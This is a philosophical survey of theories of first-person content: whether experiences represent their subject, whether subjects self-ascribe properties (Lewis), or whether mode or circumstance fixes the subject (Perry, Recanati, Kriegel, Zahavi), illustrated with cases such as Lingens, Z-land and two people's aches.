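Suppose that the god on the tallest mountain looks at the god who lives there, who is in fact himself, and thinks, "He lives on the tallest mountain." He ascribes the right property to the right god, but he still does not know who he is. So self-ascribing a property cannot just be ascribing it to someone who happens to be oneself. Holton concludes that Lewis has to treat self-ascription as fundamental and unanalysable. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a related complaint, which Paul quotes. They say that one could solve the same puzzles by keeping sets of worlds as the objects of belief and adding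 a special attitude of "self-believing". If so, the solution does not come from making properties the objects of belief.

Holton objects that a primitive relation of self-ascription requires an almost Cartesian starting point, presumably because every thought about anything else rests on a thought about oneself. He also thinks it makes thoughts unmanageably complex when they involve "we" or when the first-person pronoun is not the subject. "She chose me" seems easier to account for than "We are lost", because its content can simply be the property of being someone she chose. To think "We are lost", the thinker must self-ascribe membership of some lost group, and the account must specify which group without using "we".

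Lewis's defenders reply that self-ascription is less mysterious than it sounds. The sentence "It is raining" is true or false only relative to a place and a time. Similarly, the property of having a stomach-ache is true or false only relative to an individual, and a theory of belief can stipulate that this individual is the believer. To self-ascribe having a stomach-ache is then to have a belief with this property as its content, which is true if and only if the believer has a stomach-ache. The believer does not have to identify themselves first and then ascribe the property to that person.

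The stipulation specifies when a first-person belief is true, but not what makes it first-personal. Mach's belief about the man in the mirror is not first-personal, yet it too is true only if Mach is shabby. The defender must therefore add that the property is the content of a *first-person* belief, which was the notion that needed explaining. Ninan acknowledges that Lewis's account is not reductive. It treats as primitive the notion of a centred world being compatible with what someone believes, and Ninan explains this notion in terms of the properties that the person believes *de se* that they have. If this is a fault, many theories of belief share it. The defender can point out that the older theory, on which contents are sets of worlds, also did not explain what makes a world compatible with someone's beliefs.

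Lewis offers the beginnings of an explanation of self-ascription. He thinks beliefs and desires are whatever states play certain causal roles. On this view, a person self-ascribes being attacked by a bear if they are in a state that such attacks typically cause and that makes someone who wants to survive curl up. This explains self-ascription by what the state does rather than by what it represents. The explanation resembles Rosenthal's best reply to the regress, in which readiness to act replaces acts of identification.

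Paul doubts that Lewis can secure self-ascription just by stipulating it. She suggests that someone who self-ascribes a property grasps it in a subjective way, much as a person who sees red for the first time gains a new way of grasping facts they already knew about red. If she is right, the first-person element is part of how the thought represents. Even without her suggestion, Lewis's stipulation makes the believer the individual relative to whom the content is true or false. François Recanati develops this idea into a version of the third account.

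### From beliefs to experiences

Lewis wrote about beliefs and desires, not experiences such as aches. Sebastián (2020), in *Perspectival self-consciousness and ego-dissolution*, extends the idea to experience. When he looks at his black coffee mug, his experience conveys that there is a black mug. He thinks it also conveys that he himself stands in a visual relation to the mug. In his view, every ordinary experience has some such first-person element, and subjective character consists in this element. The question is what role the subject plays in making the experience accurate or inaccurate.

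Sebastián rejects two ways of putting the subject into the content. On the first, the experience represents a particular person, so it conveys that Miguel Sebastián sees a mug. He objects that the experience does not convey who he is, and that someone else could look at the mug and have an experience that felt exactly the same. He argues that this would be impossible if each experience represented a different person. On the second, the experience represents only that *some* subject sees a mug. He objects that the experience would then be accurate even if only someone else saw the mug.

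He concludes that the experience involves a self-attribution that requires neither concepts nor any identification of oneself. He calls its content *perspectival*. Many people can share this content, and it is accurate for each person only if that person is as it presents them. For an ache, the content would be the property of having an ache now.

On this view, a person is aware of themselves in every experience, although no component of the experience stands for them. Sebastián's position is therefore hard to place in Barbieri's terms. It is egological because it includes this self-awareness, but Sebastián agrees with O'Conaill that the content need not include the person. O'Conaill's content "now it is painful" has no place for an individual, whereas the property of being in pain has one, which each person who has the experience fills for themselves.

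A defender of the first account might say that every ache contains a component that works like "I". It would follow the same rule in everyone but refer to a different person in each. The shared rule would explain why the aches feel alike. To rule this out, Sebastián needs the stronger assumption that experiences that feel alike also have the same *content*.

It is also unclear how much of subjective character the account explains. On Lewis's theory, every belief is a self-ascription. Someone in dreamless sleep still believes that they live in Mexico City, and so self-ascribes living there, but there is nothing it is like for them to have this belief at the time. Self-ascription alone therefore cannot make a state conscious. Sebastián's account needs something that sets the self-attribution in experience apart. That it requires no concepts does not seem to be enough, since an unconscious perception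 might not require them either.

Sebastián also disagrees with Kriegel about which creatures have first-person experiences. Kriegel accepts that adult human experience has first-personal content, but denies that all experience must have it, because the experiences of infants and animals might not. Sebastián finds this restriction ad hoc. He argues that we can't justifiably say infants lack first-person representations without a theory of what it takes to have one.

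He has since asked what perspectival content does that simpler representations could not. In a talk summarised by UPF, a university in Barcelona, he compares it with "egocentric" maps, which encode where objects are in relation to a body part, such as a hand or a retina. These maps can guide a reach and keep track of objects as the body moves. But he argues that a complete map of this kind might show what a certain body can do without settling whether *I* can do those things. A sceptic could reply that if the map already controls the correct arm, nothing is left to settle. Sebastián answers that deliberation and responsibility involve more than controlling an arm, since people also have to keep track of things like "my promise" and "my fault".

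### Whether first-person thought needs a special content

Cappelen and Dever argue in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that cases like Perry's reveal nothing special about the first person. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where or when. In their variation on Perry's shopper case, which Paul quotes, the narrator pushes a cart around a supermarket looking for Clark Kent, to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. When the narrator realises that Superman is Clark Kent, he stops looking and tells Superman to clean up. His new belief explains his new behaviour, just as Perry's did, but it is not about himself.

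Cappelen and Dever conclude that Perry's case is just one more example of thinking about one thing in two ways, as people can think of Venus as the morning star or as the evening star. Every theory of thought needs to explain such cases, and the sceptics expect the same explanation to work for "I". Ofra Magidor also sees no need to revise theories of content for first-person thoughts.

This reply works against the example of the two gods. Lewis says that they know every proposition, but by this he means every set of worlds, and sets of worlds cannot distinguish thoughts about the morning star from thoughts about the evening star either. If propositions are more finely divided, a god may know every set of worlds that contains his own without knowing the proposition he would express by "I am on the tallest mountain." Lewis leaves room for this, since he says he has no quarrel with the view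 that people believe propositions in some other sense, and he does not claim that only properties can be the contents of belief.

The case of Lingens shows what may still be special about "I". The narrator in the supermarket needs only to learn that Superman is Clark Kent, whereas Lingens can read a whole biography of Rudolf Lingens and still wonder, after each new fact, whether it is about him. The sceptic can answer that Lingens lacks a thought involving the "I" way of thinking, just as the narrator lacked a thought connecting two other ways of thinking. But the sceptic must then say whether different people can share what they think when they use "I".

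Sebastián (2022), in *Conscious Perception in Favour of Essential Indexicality*, uses this question to sort the positions. On traditional theories, contents are *portable*, meaning that different people can have thoughts with the same content, and *global*, meaning that a complete description of the world settles whether a content is true. Some philosophers deny that contents are portable. Frege, for example, held that each person is presented to themselves in a way that they are presented to no one else. Lewis denies that contents are global, and the sceptics accept both claims.

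### A sound from the left

Lewis's case for shared contents that are not global depends on assigning the same belief to Hume and Heimson because what is in their heads is the same. Cappelen and Dever reject the assumption that what people believe depends only on what is in their heads. Sebastián therefore argues from conscious experience instead. He uses one of Cappelen and Dever's examples, in which Berit and John are in different places and each hears a sound coming from the left.

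Suppose that what it is like for Berit to hear the sound is exactly what it is like for John. On many theories of consciousness, experiences alike in this way share a content. That content cannot be that there is a sound to Berit's left, because John's experience conveys nothing about Berit. The shared content must therefore be portable. Now suppose that Berit hears a real sound and John has an illusion. The shared content is true for Berit and false for John, although they live in the same world, so it is not global. Sebastián concludes that the content is perspectival.

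Cappelen and Dever have an answer to arguments like this one. Berit and John may share only a property, that of being someone with a sound to their left, and a property by itself is neither true nor false. Only Berit's own experience, which ascribes the property to Berit, is accurate or inaccurate. Sebastián replies that all experiences of this kind convey some common information, and that any of them is inaccurate if its own subject has no sound to the left. He then considers whether a richer property could capture this without self-ascription:

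- The property might be that of being the subject of *Berit's experience* and having a sound to one's left. This cannot be the content of John's experience, because he is not the subject of hers.
- The property might be that of being the subject of *an experience like Berit's* and having a sound to one's left. Berit has this property, so something does have it even while John is hallucinating, but this does not make his experience accurate.

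The question each time is whether the person having the experience has the property. In Sebastián's view, this gives the subject the special relation to the property that Lewis called self-ascription.

Cappelen and Dever also imagine Maeve, whose perceptual system responds to the surroundings of another person, Brigid, perhaps through a camera that Brigid wears. Maeve's experience would be accurate when there is a sound to *Brigid's* left. If so, a content that is true only relative to an individual need not be first-personal, because the individual can be someone else. Sebastián thinks it more plausible that Maeve misperceives her own surroundings, as someone wearing coloured glasses misperceives the colour of an apple. He adds that John could have an experience exactly like Maeve's without any connection to Brigid, so Brigid cannot be part of the content they share.

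This last point shows that the content does not mention Brigid, but the sceptics can agree. They suggested that the *role* of the content in Maeve's perceptual system is to be true relative to Brigid. If they are right about Maeve, a shared content does not determine whose situation makes an experience accurate, so something outside the content must. Sebastián needs his claim that Maeve misperceives in order to show that the relevant situation is always the subject's.

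Sebastián's conclusion also depends on the assumptions that a hallucination can be exactly like a real perception and that experiences have contents. Some philosophers reject the first assumption and others reject the second, and Sebastián says that he has not refuted them. He claims that several mainstream theories of consciousness need perspectival content, and that this is enough to make it philosophically important.

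### Agreement and communication

Caie and Ninan (2025), in *First-Person Propositions*, accept that people self-ascribe properties, but deny that properties are the objects of belief. They think Lewis's view cannot explain how people agree. Hume and Heimson both self-ascribe being Hume, so Lewis gives their beliefs the same object, yet they disagree about who is Hume. It doesn't help to say instead that two beliefs agree if they cannot differ in truth value. If Heimson and a man called Marcus each believe that they are Hume, neither could be right, so their beliefs cannot differ in truth value, but they still disagree.

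Communication makes the difficulty worse. Suppose that Lingens has found out who he is and is talking to someone who is either Lauben or Harold. The speaker believes that he himself is tired and says so. On Lewis's view, Lingens can agree only by self-ascribing some property. Caie and Ninan hold that two people's beliefs agree only if they *must* be true or false together. To agree with Lauben, then, Lingens would need a property that he has in exactly the possible situations where Lauben is tired, and likewise for Harold. No property can meet both conditions, since either man might be tired without the other. So as long as Lingens does not know which of them is speaking, he does not know which property he would have to self-ascribe to agree with the speaker.

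A defender of Lewis will want to say that Lingens can self-ascribe the property of talking to someone who is tired. This proposal fails Caie and Ninan's test, because Lauben might have been tired without talking to Lingens. But the defender can reject the test and require only that the two beliefs be true or false together given who is actually talking to whom.

On Caie and Ninan's own view, agreement is simply believing the same proposition. If Lingens knows which proposition the speaker believes, he knows that he would agree by believing it too. But he may not be able to tell from the words "I am tired" which proposition that is, since on their view Lauben and Harold would express different propositions with those words. So he may still not know what to believe in order to agree.

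If the objects of belief are propositions, first-person beliefs must be explained in terms of propositions. Caie and Ninan consider two such explanations. On the simpler one, a person self-ascribes a property by believing the proposition that they have it, so Lingens self-ascribes being lost by believing that Lingens is lost. But then he self-ascribes being Lingens by believing that Lingens is Lingens, which is true in every possible world. Caie and Ninan consider only ideal thinkers, who believe every necessary truth, so on this account Lingens could never fail to know who he was.

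They therefore prefer an account with additional propositions. Each person $y$ has a first-personal way of thinking, $I_y$, which actually picks out $y$ but picks out other individuals in some possible worlds. As things actually are, $y$ self-ascribes a property $p$ by believing this proposition:

$$\{w : \text{the individual whom } I_y \text{ picks out in } w \text{ has } p \text{ in } w\}$$

Lingens can now fail to know who he is, because he can fail to believe that $I_{\text{Lingens}}$ picks out Lingens.

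In a talk that UPF also summarises, Matheus Valente instead holds that people can think directly about a particular thing only if they are acquainted with it, as they are with themselves. All their other thoughts are descriptive. The person the bear is attacking then believes something directly about themselves, while an onlooker believes something that merely describes the victim. The two can behave differently without disagreeing about the facts. This view would bring back the first account's component for the subject, and the need to explain why acquaintance with a certain individual is awareness of *oneself*.

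None of these proposals reduces self-ascription to belief in propositions alone, and Caie and Ninan argue that nothing could. In an example they borrow from Robert Stalnaker, Albert is in the kitchen of a house and Boris is in the basement. Each knows his own identity and location and the other's, so they may believe all the same propositions. Yet only Albert self-ascribes being in the kitchen. Explaining this difference requires at least the further fact that one set of beliefs is Albert's and the other is Boris's.

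Caie and Ninan discuss belief and knowledge, not experience, and their account would be hard to combine with Sebastián's. If Berit's experience involved $I_{\text{Berit}}$ and John's involved $I_{\text{John}}$, the two experiences would have different contents even if there were no difference in what it was like to have them. One could say that beliefs have propositions as contents while experiences have properties, since people agree and disagree by having beliefs rather than aches. But Cappelen and Dever ask how a perception could justify a belief if their contents were so different in kind. Anyone who makes this division must explain how having an ache justifies Berit's belief that she has one.

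## The view that mode or circumstance fixes the subject

Berit's ache can justify her belief that she has an ache only if something connects the ache with her. The ache need not represent her to be connected with her, and perhaps she need not ascribe anything to herself either. The truth of a thought can depend on a particular thing even if nothing in the thought stands for that thing.

### Rain in Z-land

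In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry imagines people who live in a small place called Z-land. They never travel, hear no news from elsewhere, and have no name for the place. When one of them sees rain and tells the others "It is raining", they close their windows and call off their picnics. Most people have to keep track of where it is raining, because they may have a picnic in one town and relatives in another. The Z-landers do not, because the only rain they ever learn about or prepare for is in Z-land.

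In Perry's example, a Z-lander's belief that it is raining is true only if it is raining in Z-land. Yet no component of the belief stands for Z-land, so Perry calls Z-land an *unarticulated constituent*. He distinguishes what a thought is *about*, here rain, from what it merely *concerns*, here Z-land.

This helps explain simple thoughts about oneself. Someone reaching for a cup may think only that it is on the left. The thought is true if the cup is to that person's left, but the person need not think about themselves, since nobody else's left affects where they reach. An adult could add "*my* left" if asked. In other cases the thinker could not supply what is missing. *Errepresentazioen egibaldintzak* (Esnaola, 2023) retells a later example of Perry's, in which a five-year-old called Jamaica says it is twelve o'clock. This is true only relative to a time zone, and Jamaica has never heard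 of time zones.

Esnaola argues that many philosophers have misread Perry. They take him to mean that a thought is never about the things it merely concerns, and that the Z-landers' belief has a content that is true at some places and false at others. According to Esnaola, Perry drew the line between what a thought is about and what it concerns so sharply only to explain a view he did not hold. On Perry's own view, Z-land is part of the belief's truth condition, so the belief is about Z-land as well as rain. Saying that it "concerns" Z-land only adds that no component of the belief stands for the place.

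The disagreement matters because a thought can leave out its subject in two ways. It might have no *component* for the subject but still have a *content* that includes the subject, as the belief about rain in Perry's example has a content that includes Z-land. Someone who thinks that aches represent their owners could accept this. Alternatively, the content itself might leave out the subject, so that the subject matters only in assessing whether the content is correct. François Recanati defends this second view.

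### Recanati's content, mode and circumstance

In *De re and de se* (2009), Recanati restates the theory of his book *Perspectival Thought* (2007) with an example from Gareth Evans. A person can tell without looking that their legs are crossed, by proprioception, the sense of the position of one's own body. Recanati takes the content of this state to be just the property of having crossed legs. On his view, the person whose legs they are is not part of the content.

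The mode brings the person in. Proprioception gives people information only about their own bodies, so the state is correct if and only if the person who is in it has crossed legs. To state a complete truth condition, Recanati therefore needs a content and a mode, and the mode selects the circumstance in which the content must hold. If $M(s,t)$ is the circumstance that mode $M$ selects for a subject $s$ at a time $t$, one can write the condition for a state with content $p$ as

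$$\text{the state is correct only if } p \text{ holds at } M(s,t).$$

For proprioception, $M(s,t)$ is the subject at the time of the state. For memory, it is an earlier situation in which the subject perceived something. If someone watched a man dance, their memory of it can have the same content as the original perception. Even if the man has since sat down, the memory is correct because he was dancing in that earlier situation.

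The formula uses "only if" because a mode can impose further requirements. Suppose a blind person hallucinates a man dancing in front of them, and by coincidence a man really is dancing there. Recanati denies that this is a true perception, because the dancing did not cause the experience. He attributes this causal requirement to the perceptual mode, not to anything the experience represents.

Recanati calls thoughts that leave the thinker out of their content in this way *implicitly* de se. He allows that people also represent themselves. Someone who sees crossed legs in a mirror and thinks "My legs are crossed" uses a concept of themselves, which Recanati compares to a file of information about one person. A person can also reach this thought from proprioception, perhaps to contrast their own legs with a neighbour's, and so make explicit the subject that the mode had already fixed. Recanati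 uses the distinction to explain why people cannot be mistaken about whom some of their first-person judgements concern.

### What belongs in the content

Recanati and Lewis agree about the content of the proprioceptive state but disagree about the content of seeing a man dance. For Lewis, every thought is a self-ascription, so its content must be a property that the thinker could have at the time. The man's dancing is not a property of the person watching him. Lewis therefore takes the content of the experience to be the property of *seeing* the man dance, and the content of the later memory to be the property of *having seen* him dance. Recanati denies that self-ascription is the mode of every thought, so he can leave seeing and remembering out of the content.

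The philosophers he calls reflexivists, among them John Searle and James Higginbotham, include more in the content of an experience than Lewis does. They hold that an experience represents itself and its subject as well as the scene.

| Account | Content of feeling one's legs crossed | Content of seeing the man dance |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivism | The subject of this state has crossed legs | The subject of this state is seeing the man dance |
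| Lewis | Having crossed legs | Seeing the man dance |
| Recanati | Having crossed legs | The man's dancing |

Recanati objects that reflexivists and Lewis include in a thought's content things that the thinker may be unable to represent. A small child can watch a man dance without having the concepts to represent her own visual state, herself as its subject, or the relation between them and the man. Thoughts about absent people raise a similar problem. A chain of speakers who passed on Cicero's name connects him with people who think about him today. If their thoughts had to represent this connection, these people would need the concept of such a chain, which few have. Lewis could answer that they think of Cicero as the man they have heard of under that name. Recanati doubts that anyone who gives this answer can still hold that people think about some things without describing them.

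He also argues that these additions are unnecessary, since the mode already accounts for them. Kriegel borrows Jon Barwise and Perry's name for the underlying mistake, the "fallacy of misplaced information". He explains it as treating a commitment that comes with an attitude as part of the attitude's content. For comparison, a person who hears a friend say "It is raining" over the phone learns that the friend is awake, but the friend did not say so.

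A reflexivist can reply that the child's lack of concepts proves little, because perception may represent things for which the perceiver has no concepts. The reflexivist can also define a state's content as everything that must be the case for the state to be correct. On that definition the subject is part of the content, and the charge of misplacing information is only a dispute over the word "content".

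One reason to prefer Recanati's narrower notion of content is that it lets a memory preserve what a perception represented. Lewis might answer that the content should change, because someone who sees a bear attacking has a reason to curl up and someone who remembers an attack does not. But Recanati can explain this by the difference in mode between perceiving and remembering, just as the difference between believing and wanting explains why people act differently when they believe something than when they want it. His theory therefore handles the example at least as well as Lewis's, though the example does not show that Lewis's is wrong.

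### Kriegel's argument that inner awareness represents experiences as "in me"

Kriegel applies a similar idea to inner awareness, but he begins with perception. At a jazz concert he attended, his hearing was correct because the sounds he heard were being played in that club on that night. If the club had been silent, he would have been hallucinating, even if the same sounds had been played there a year earlier or were being played in a concert hall on the other side of the planet. So whether hearing is correct depends on time and place. Yet nobody hears the here and now the way they hear a saxophone, since the present moment has no timbre. Kriegel concludes that here and now are part of how perception represents sounds, not part of what it represents.

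He then considers a person who introspects and takes themselves to feel irritable, when in fact they feel frustrated and anxious. Their inner awareness is incorrect. It would not help if they had felt irritable a year ago, or if a friend felt irritable now. Inner awareness therefore resembles perception in representing things as present, but it has no "here". The letters of "elephant" that Kriegel saw in his mind did not seem to be in the room with him, as his chair was. In place of "here", inner awareness has "in me". The argument for this last claim has three premises:

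1. A person's inner awareness of a feeling is correct only if the feeling occurs in that person.
2. The person is not among the things they are inwardly aware of, and so is not part of the content.
3. Only content and mode determine when a state is correct.
4. So the person enters the correctness condition through the mode.

Kriegel explains for-me-ness by saying that an ache is for someone because the awareness built into the ache represents it as occurring in them.

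He offers this as a way to reinterpret Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume reported that when he looked into himself he always found some particular perception, such as heat, cold, love or hatred. He wrote, "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception". Since he thought legitimate ideas must come from experience, he concluded, with some hesitation, that people have no legitimate idea of a self.

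Kriegel thinks Hume was right that he found no self among the things he introspected, but wrong to expect one there. Someone who searched through their beliefs for one about truth might find none, although they take everything they believe to be true. In the same way, the self might be missing from everything a person introspects because it belongs to how they introspect. In *The Three Circles of Consciousness*, Kriegel gives a further reason why introspection would not reveal for-me-ness. When someone introspects an experience, its for-me-ness *is* the introspecting, and introspection reveals the rest of the experience but not itself.

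Kriegel offers all this as a hypothesis. He says only that he suspects Hume was right, and he leaves open the possibility that the self is part of the content.

### Errors that inner awareness cannot make

The premise that a feeling must occur in the right person is plausible for the introspective error Kriegel describes. It is harder to apply to the awareness built into every experience, where he needs the premise to explain for-me-ness. Kriegel holds that this built-in awareness can never be incorrect, because the way an experience feels just is the way it appears to that awareness. So the fact that an ache is someone else's could never make the awareness incorrect.

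A state can have a correctness condition that it always meets. Nobody can say "I am here now" falsely, but the sentence still has a truth condition, and the speaker is part of it. The awareness built into an ache might likewise have a condition that includes the person. But Kriegel identified that condition by finding an error and then showing that a friend's irritability would not remove the error. If there are no errors, he needs another way to show that the person belongs in the condition.

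Kriegel could extend his conclusion from introspection to built-in awareness. In *The Three Circles of Consciousness*, he holds that introspecting moves a person's built-in awareness from the periphery of attention to the centre, without creating a new state. If only attention shifts, the mode should stay the same. But something else must change too, because introspection can be wrong, whereas built-in awareness cannot.

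An obvious possible source of error in introspection is classification, since a person may wrongly judge that what they feel is irritability. Kriegel gives this explanation some support, because he accepts that a simpler kind of introspection, which involves no belief and which Giustina calls primitive, cannot be wrong. But if the error comes from the judgement, the correctness condition that Kriegel found may belong to the judgement rather than to the awareness it is based on.

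Kriegel's self-representational theory also offers a simpler explanation of why a friend's ache is irrelevant. On this theory, an ache represents itself specifically, as this very ache. A friend's ache cannot make that representation correct, because it is a different ache. The content alone would then rule out other people's aches, and the mode would have nothing to add. Kriegel could correctly reply that a person who wrongly thinks they are irritable cannot be representing a particular irritable feeling, since there isn't one, but this again concerns introspective error rather than built-in awareness.

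### What introspection can find

The case for leaving the person out of the content depends on Hume's observation. Kriegel says the self does not appear to inner awareness the way the quality of irritability does. But a thing can appear without contributing a quality of its own. Kriegel mentions a dispute over whether people hear only sounds or also the things making them. If a listener hears a saxophone by hearing its sound, the saxophone does not add a second sound. A person might likewise be aware of themselves in being aware of their irritability, without any extra feeling. Brentano held a view of this kind. He thought experiences might be modifications of a mental substance, in which case that substance is in a sense the only thing anyone is inwardly aware of.

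Kriegel's own work raises a more serious difficulty. In *The Three Circles of Consciousness*, he distinguishes representing something *as F* from *representing-as-F* something. The belief that ghosts exist includes existence in its content. Someone who believes *in* ghosts is just as committed to their existence, but the content of their belief is only ghosts, and Kriegel takes the commitment to come from the attitude. He treats fear the same way. Someone who fears a snake fears the snake and not its dangerousness, so their fear represents-as-dangerous the snake.

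Kriegel then doubts that we can distinguish these structures by introspection. Introspection can show that fear involves both a snake and danger, but not whether the danger belongs to the content or to the attitude. He uses this point against philosophers who think that introspection reveals only the contents of experience, but it applies equally to Hume. Someone who finds that an ache seems to be their own cannot tell by introspection whether "their own" belongs to the content or to the attitude. So even if Hume shows that the self is not a separate object alongside heat and cold, he does not show that inner awareness represents-as-mine an ache rather than representing the ache as mine.

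Kriegel says that, for this reason, his other arguments about attitudes do not rest on introspection alone. With fear, he can point out that the snake might bite but its dangerousness cannot. He has no equally clear argument about the self, because a person with an ache can be both the one who hurts and the one they worry about.

### Whether correctness depends only on content and mode

The Z-landers count against the assumption that only content and mode determine correctness. Suppose, as on Recanati's approach, that Z-land is not part of the content of their belief. It does not seem to be part of the mode either, because the Z-landers believe things in the same way as everyone else. Their belief concerns Z-land because they live and act there. Place would then enter the correctness condition only through the circumstance.

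The actual world is an even more general example. A belief that it is raining is true only if it is raining in the believer's world, even if the believer has never thought about possible worlds. The belief's truth depends on that world because the belief occurs there. Similarly, perhaps the accuracy of inner awareness depends on a particular person because the awareness occurs in that person.

Recanati's treatment of memory suggests a reply for Kriegel. A person can see rain and remember rain at the same moment. The accuracy of the perception depends on the present and that of the memory on the past, although both occur in the present. The circumstance in which a state occurs therefore does not always determine which circumstance its accuracy depends on, and sometimes the mode has to determine this. Kriegel draws a similar contrast between recollection, which represents things as past, and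 inner awareness, which represents experiences as occurring now.

The reply works better for time than for the person. Memory provides a contrast with "now", but people have no faculty that makes them aware of someone else's aches from the inside, so there are no alternative subjects for the mode to distinguish. The closest example is Maeve, whose perceptual system responds to Brigid's surroundings. If Maeve's perceptions can be correct about what is to *Brigid's* left, then something other than where they occur must determine whose left matters, and it could be their mode. But the example provides no such contrast if Sebastián is right that Maeve merely misperceives her own surroundings.

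### A feature of the state or a fact outside it

The view that inner awareness does not represent its subject therefore has two versions. On the *mode version*, inner awareness has a psychological feature, like the one that distinguishes belief from desire, by which it represents an experience as the subject's own. On the *circumstance version*, inner awareness has no such feature. Its content is something like "pain now", and because it occurs in Berit, its correctness depends on whether Berit is in pain.

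Kriegel holds the mode version. Recanati's theory can support either version, because he says that the mode selects the circumstance but does not say that the subject must feel or notice the selection. Proprioception may concern one's own legs simply because one's nerves run to them, which is a fact about the body that one need not represent at all.

The two versions can agree about when each state is correct, so cases of error cannot show which is right. They differ over for-me-ness. A wall thermometer illustrates the circumstance version. It is accurate if it matches the temperature of the room it is in, although nothing in it represents the room. Its reading concerns that room but is not *for* the room or the thermometer. If for-me-ness is something felt, the circumstance version leaves it unexplained.

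The circumstance version suits Jesse Prinz's position, since he denies that for-me-ness is part of how an experience feels. He holds that a person's goals, interests and history affect everything they experience, so the self is present as a constraint on experience, but that nobody experiences ownership. Zahavi and Kriegel object that this describes a fact about consciousness but leaves out something people find in it. Someone who shares their view could still accept the circumstance version as an account of correctness, but would need to explain for-me-ness in another way.

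Guillot (2013), in *The Limits of Selflessness*, similarly distinguishes the modest aim of describing the content of first-person thoughts from the ambitious aim of explaining what is special about a person's knowledge of themselves. Such theories might have either aim. The ones she examines give "It hurts!" a content with no subject, roughly "there is pain", and evaluate it relative to a circumstance that includes a person, a time, a place and perhaps a standard of sensitivity to pain, as well as a world.

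Guillot argues that the ambitious aim fails because these theories rely on an ambiguous notion of a "centre", the individual relative to whom a content is true. The notion can be read thinly, as any individual on a list of coordinates, even one with no point of view, or richly, as something like a subject with its own perspective. Guillot thinks the theories need the rich reading to explain self-knowledge, but that it takes away much of their explanatory power. She therefore also doubts that they are simpler than theories on which people represent themselves.

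The mode version adds a feature to the state itself, but this feature cannot determine the subject alone. Berit and John can share a mode, just as two people can both have beliefs. If Berit's inner awareness represents-as-in-me her ache and John's represents-as-in-me his, the shared mode does not explain why one state concerns Berit and the other concerns John. That depends on whose state each one is, which is the outside fact the circumstance version relies on. The mode version therefore needs this fact too, and it also has to explain what the extra feature contributes.

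Perhaps a person represents an ache as their own by being ready to rest, complain or see a doctor because of it. This would fit the comparison with belief, since taking something to be true plausibly includes being ready to act on it. But Kriegel cannot say that for-me-ness consists in this readiness, because he argues that what an experience is like is actually present in it, whereas a functional role like this one is only a disposition. He must therefore treat representing-as-in-me as a felt feature that explains the readiness, which leaves the feature itself with little explanation beyond a phrase that already contains "me".

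### Why Zahavi's "how" is not a mode

Zahavi's claim that the "me" belongs to how people experience things is easy to read as a restatement of the mode version, especially since he wrote *For-Me-Ness* with Kriegel. Zahavi and Kriegel argue there that their view is compatible with what Hume found, since for-me-ness is not a separate item among a person's experiences. A person recognises the taste of lemon and the smell of mint by noticing how those experiences differ, and for-me-ness by noticing what stays the same across them.

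But modes also differ from one experience to another. Zahavi and Kriegel compare seeing an apple with remembering a banana. These experiences differ in both content and mode, yet each is like something for the person who has it. For-me-ness therefore cannot be the mode of either experience. In *The Three Circles of Consciousness*, Kriegel pictures for-me-ness as the innermost of three circles, with features that vary with mode in the middle circle and features that vary with content in the outermost. He can still explain for-me-ness by a mode, because he thinks each experience contains an inner awareness with its own mode.

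Zahavi cannot explain it this way without giving up his view of inner awareness. Like other phenomenologists, he denies that the experience is an object of inner awareness. If inner awareness does not represent the experience, it has no content to represent in one way or another. Zahavi uses "how" for the way a person lives through an experience, which is directly present only to them.

Kriegel's argument cannot establish this view either, because it starts from the conditions under which inner awareness is correct. A state that represents nothing is neither correct nor incorrect, so it has no correctness conditions that could include the subject. Zahavi therefore avoids the problems about error and circumstance. But he also cannot use Kriegel's comparison with belief and desire to explain what he means by "how", and must rely on a description of experience that philosophers such as Prinz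 do not accept.

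## One ache described in three ways

Anna and Bea are sitting side by side. At noon Anna's stomach aches and she is inwardly aware of the ache, while Bea has no ache. On all three accounts, Anna's awareness represents something, so it can be correct or incorrect.

On the first account, Anna is part of what her awareness represents. If a component that works like "I" refers to her, the content is that Anna has an ache at noon. The reflexivists whom Recanati criticises would say instead that a description picks her out, so the content would be that the subject of this awareness has an ache.

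On the second account, the content is the property of having an ache. In *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Turner (2009) gives the natural rule that an attitude with this kind of content fits a world if and only if its holder has the property in that world. Anna self-ascribes the property, so her attitude fits a world only if she has an ache there.

On the third account, the content is just "pain", or "there is pain". This content must be true of Anna's situation at noon, either because her awareness has a mode that selects her or because the awareness occurs in her.

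| Account | Content of Anna's awareness | What makes it concern Anna | Correct if and only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience represents its subject | That Anna has an ache at noon | A component refers to her | It is true that Anna has an ache at noon |
| The subject self-ascribes a property | Having an ache | She self-ascribes the property | Anna has the property at noon |
| Mode or circumstance fixes the subject | Pain | The mode selects her, or the awareness occurs in her | "Pain" holds of Anna's situation at noon |

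All three accounts count Anna's awareness as correct. Now suppose that Bea has the ache and Anna does not, but Anna mistakes a nervous flutter in her stomach for one. (Kriegel would say that only her introspection can go wrong in this way, not the awareness built into her experience.) All three accounts now count Anna's awareness as incorrect, despite Bea's ache. The third account gives this result only if "there is pain" is about Anna's situation. If it meant that someone somewhere is in pain, Bea's ache would make Anna's awareness correct.

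### Why the verdicts agree

Turner pairs each property with a function that takes an individual and returns a proposition about that individual. If $p$ is the function for having an ache, then

$$p(\text{Anna}) = \text{the proposition that Anna has an ache}.$$

On the first account, the content of Anna's awareness is the proposition $p(\text{Anna})$. On the second, the content is the property, and Anna is the individual it concerns because she self-ascribes it. On the third, the mode or the circumstance supplies the individual. On all three accounts, whether Anna's awareness is correct depends on whether $p(\text{Anna})$ is true, but only on the first does her awareness represent that proposition.

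Turner needs the function because his natural rule fails for some attitudes. Suppose Anna's ache becomes so bad that she wishes she did not exist. If nothing can have a property in a world where it does not exist, then there is no world in which Anna has the property of non-existence. By the natural rule, no world would satisfy her wish, even though she is absent from many possible worlds. Turner instead compares the wish with such a world from outside. The wish fits the world if the proposition that Anna does not exist is true of it, even though Anna is not there to have any properties.

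Awareness of an ache does not raise this problem, because every ache belongs to someone. But extending the second or third account to wishes requires a repair of this kind, because a world without Anna contains no situation of hers. The first account seems to do better, since its content is already a proposition, though Turner points out that it faces a parallel problem if a proposition about a person exists only in worlds where that person does.

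### What Anna and Bea can share

Suppose Bea's stomach also starts to ache, and the two aches feel exactly alike. On the first account, Anna's awareness represents that Anna has an ache and Bea's represents that Bea has one, so the contents differ. They still differ on the reflexivist's description, because "this awareness" picks out a different awareness in each of them. On the other two accounts, the contents are the same.

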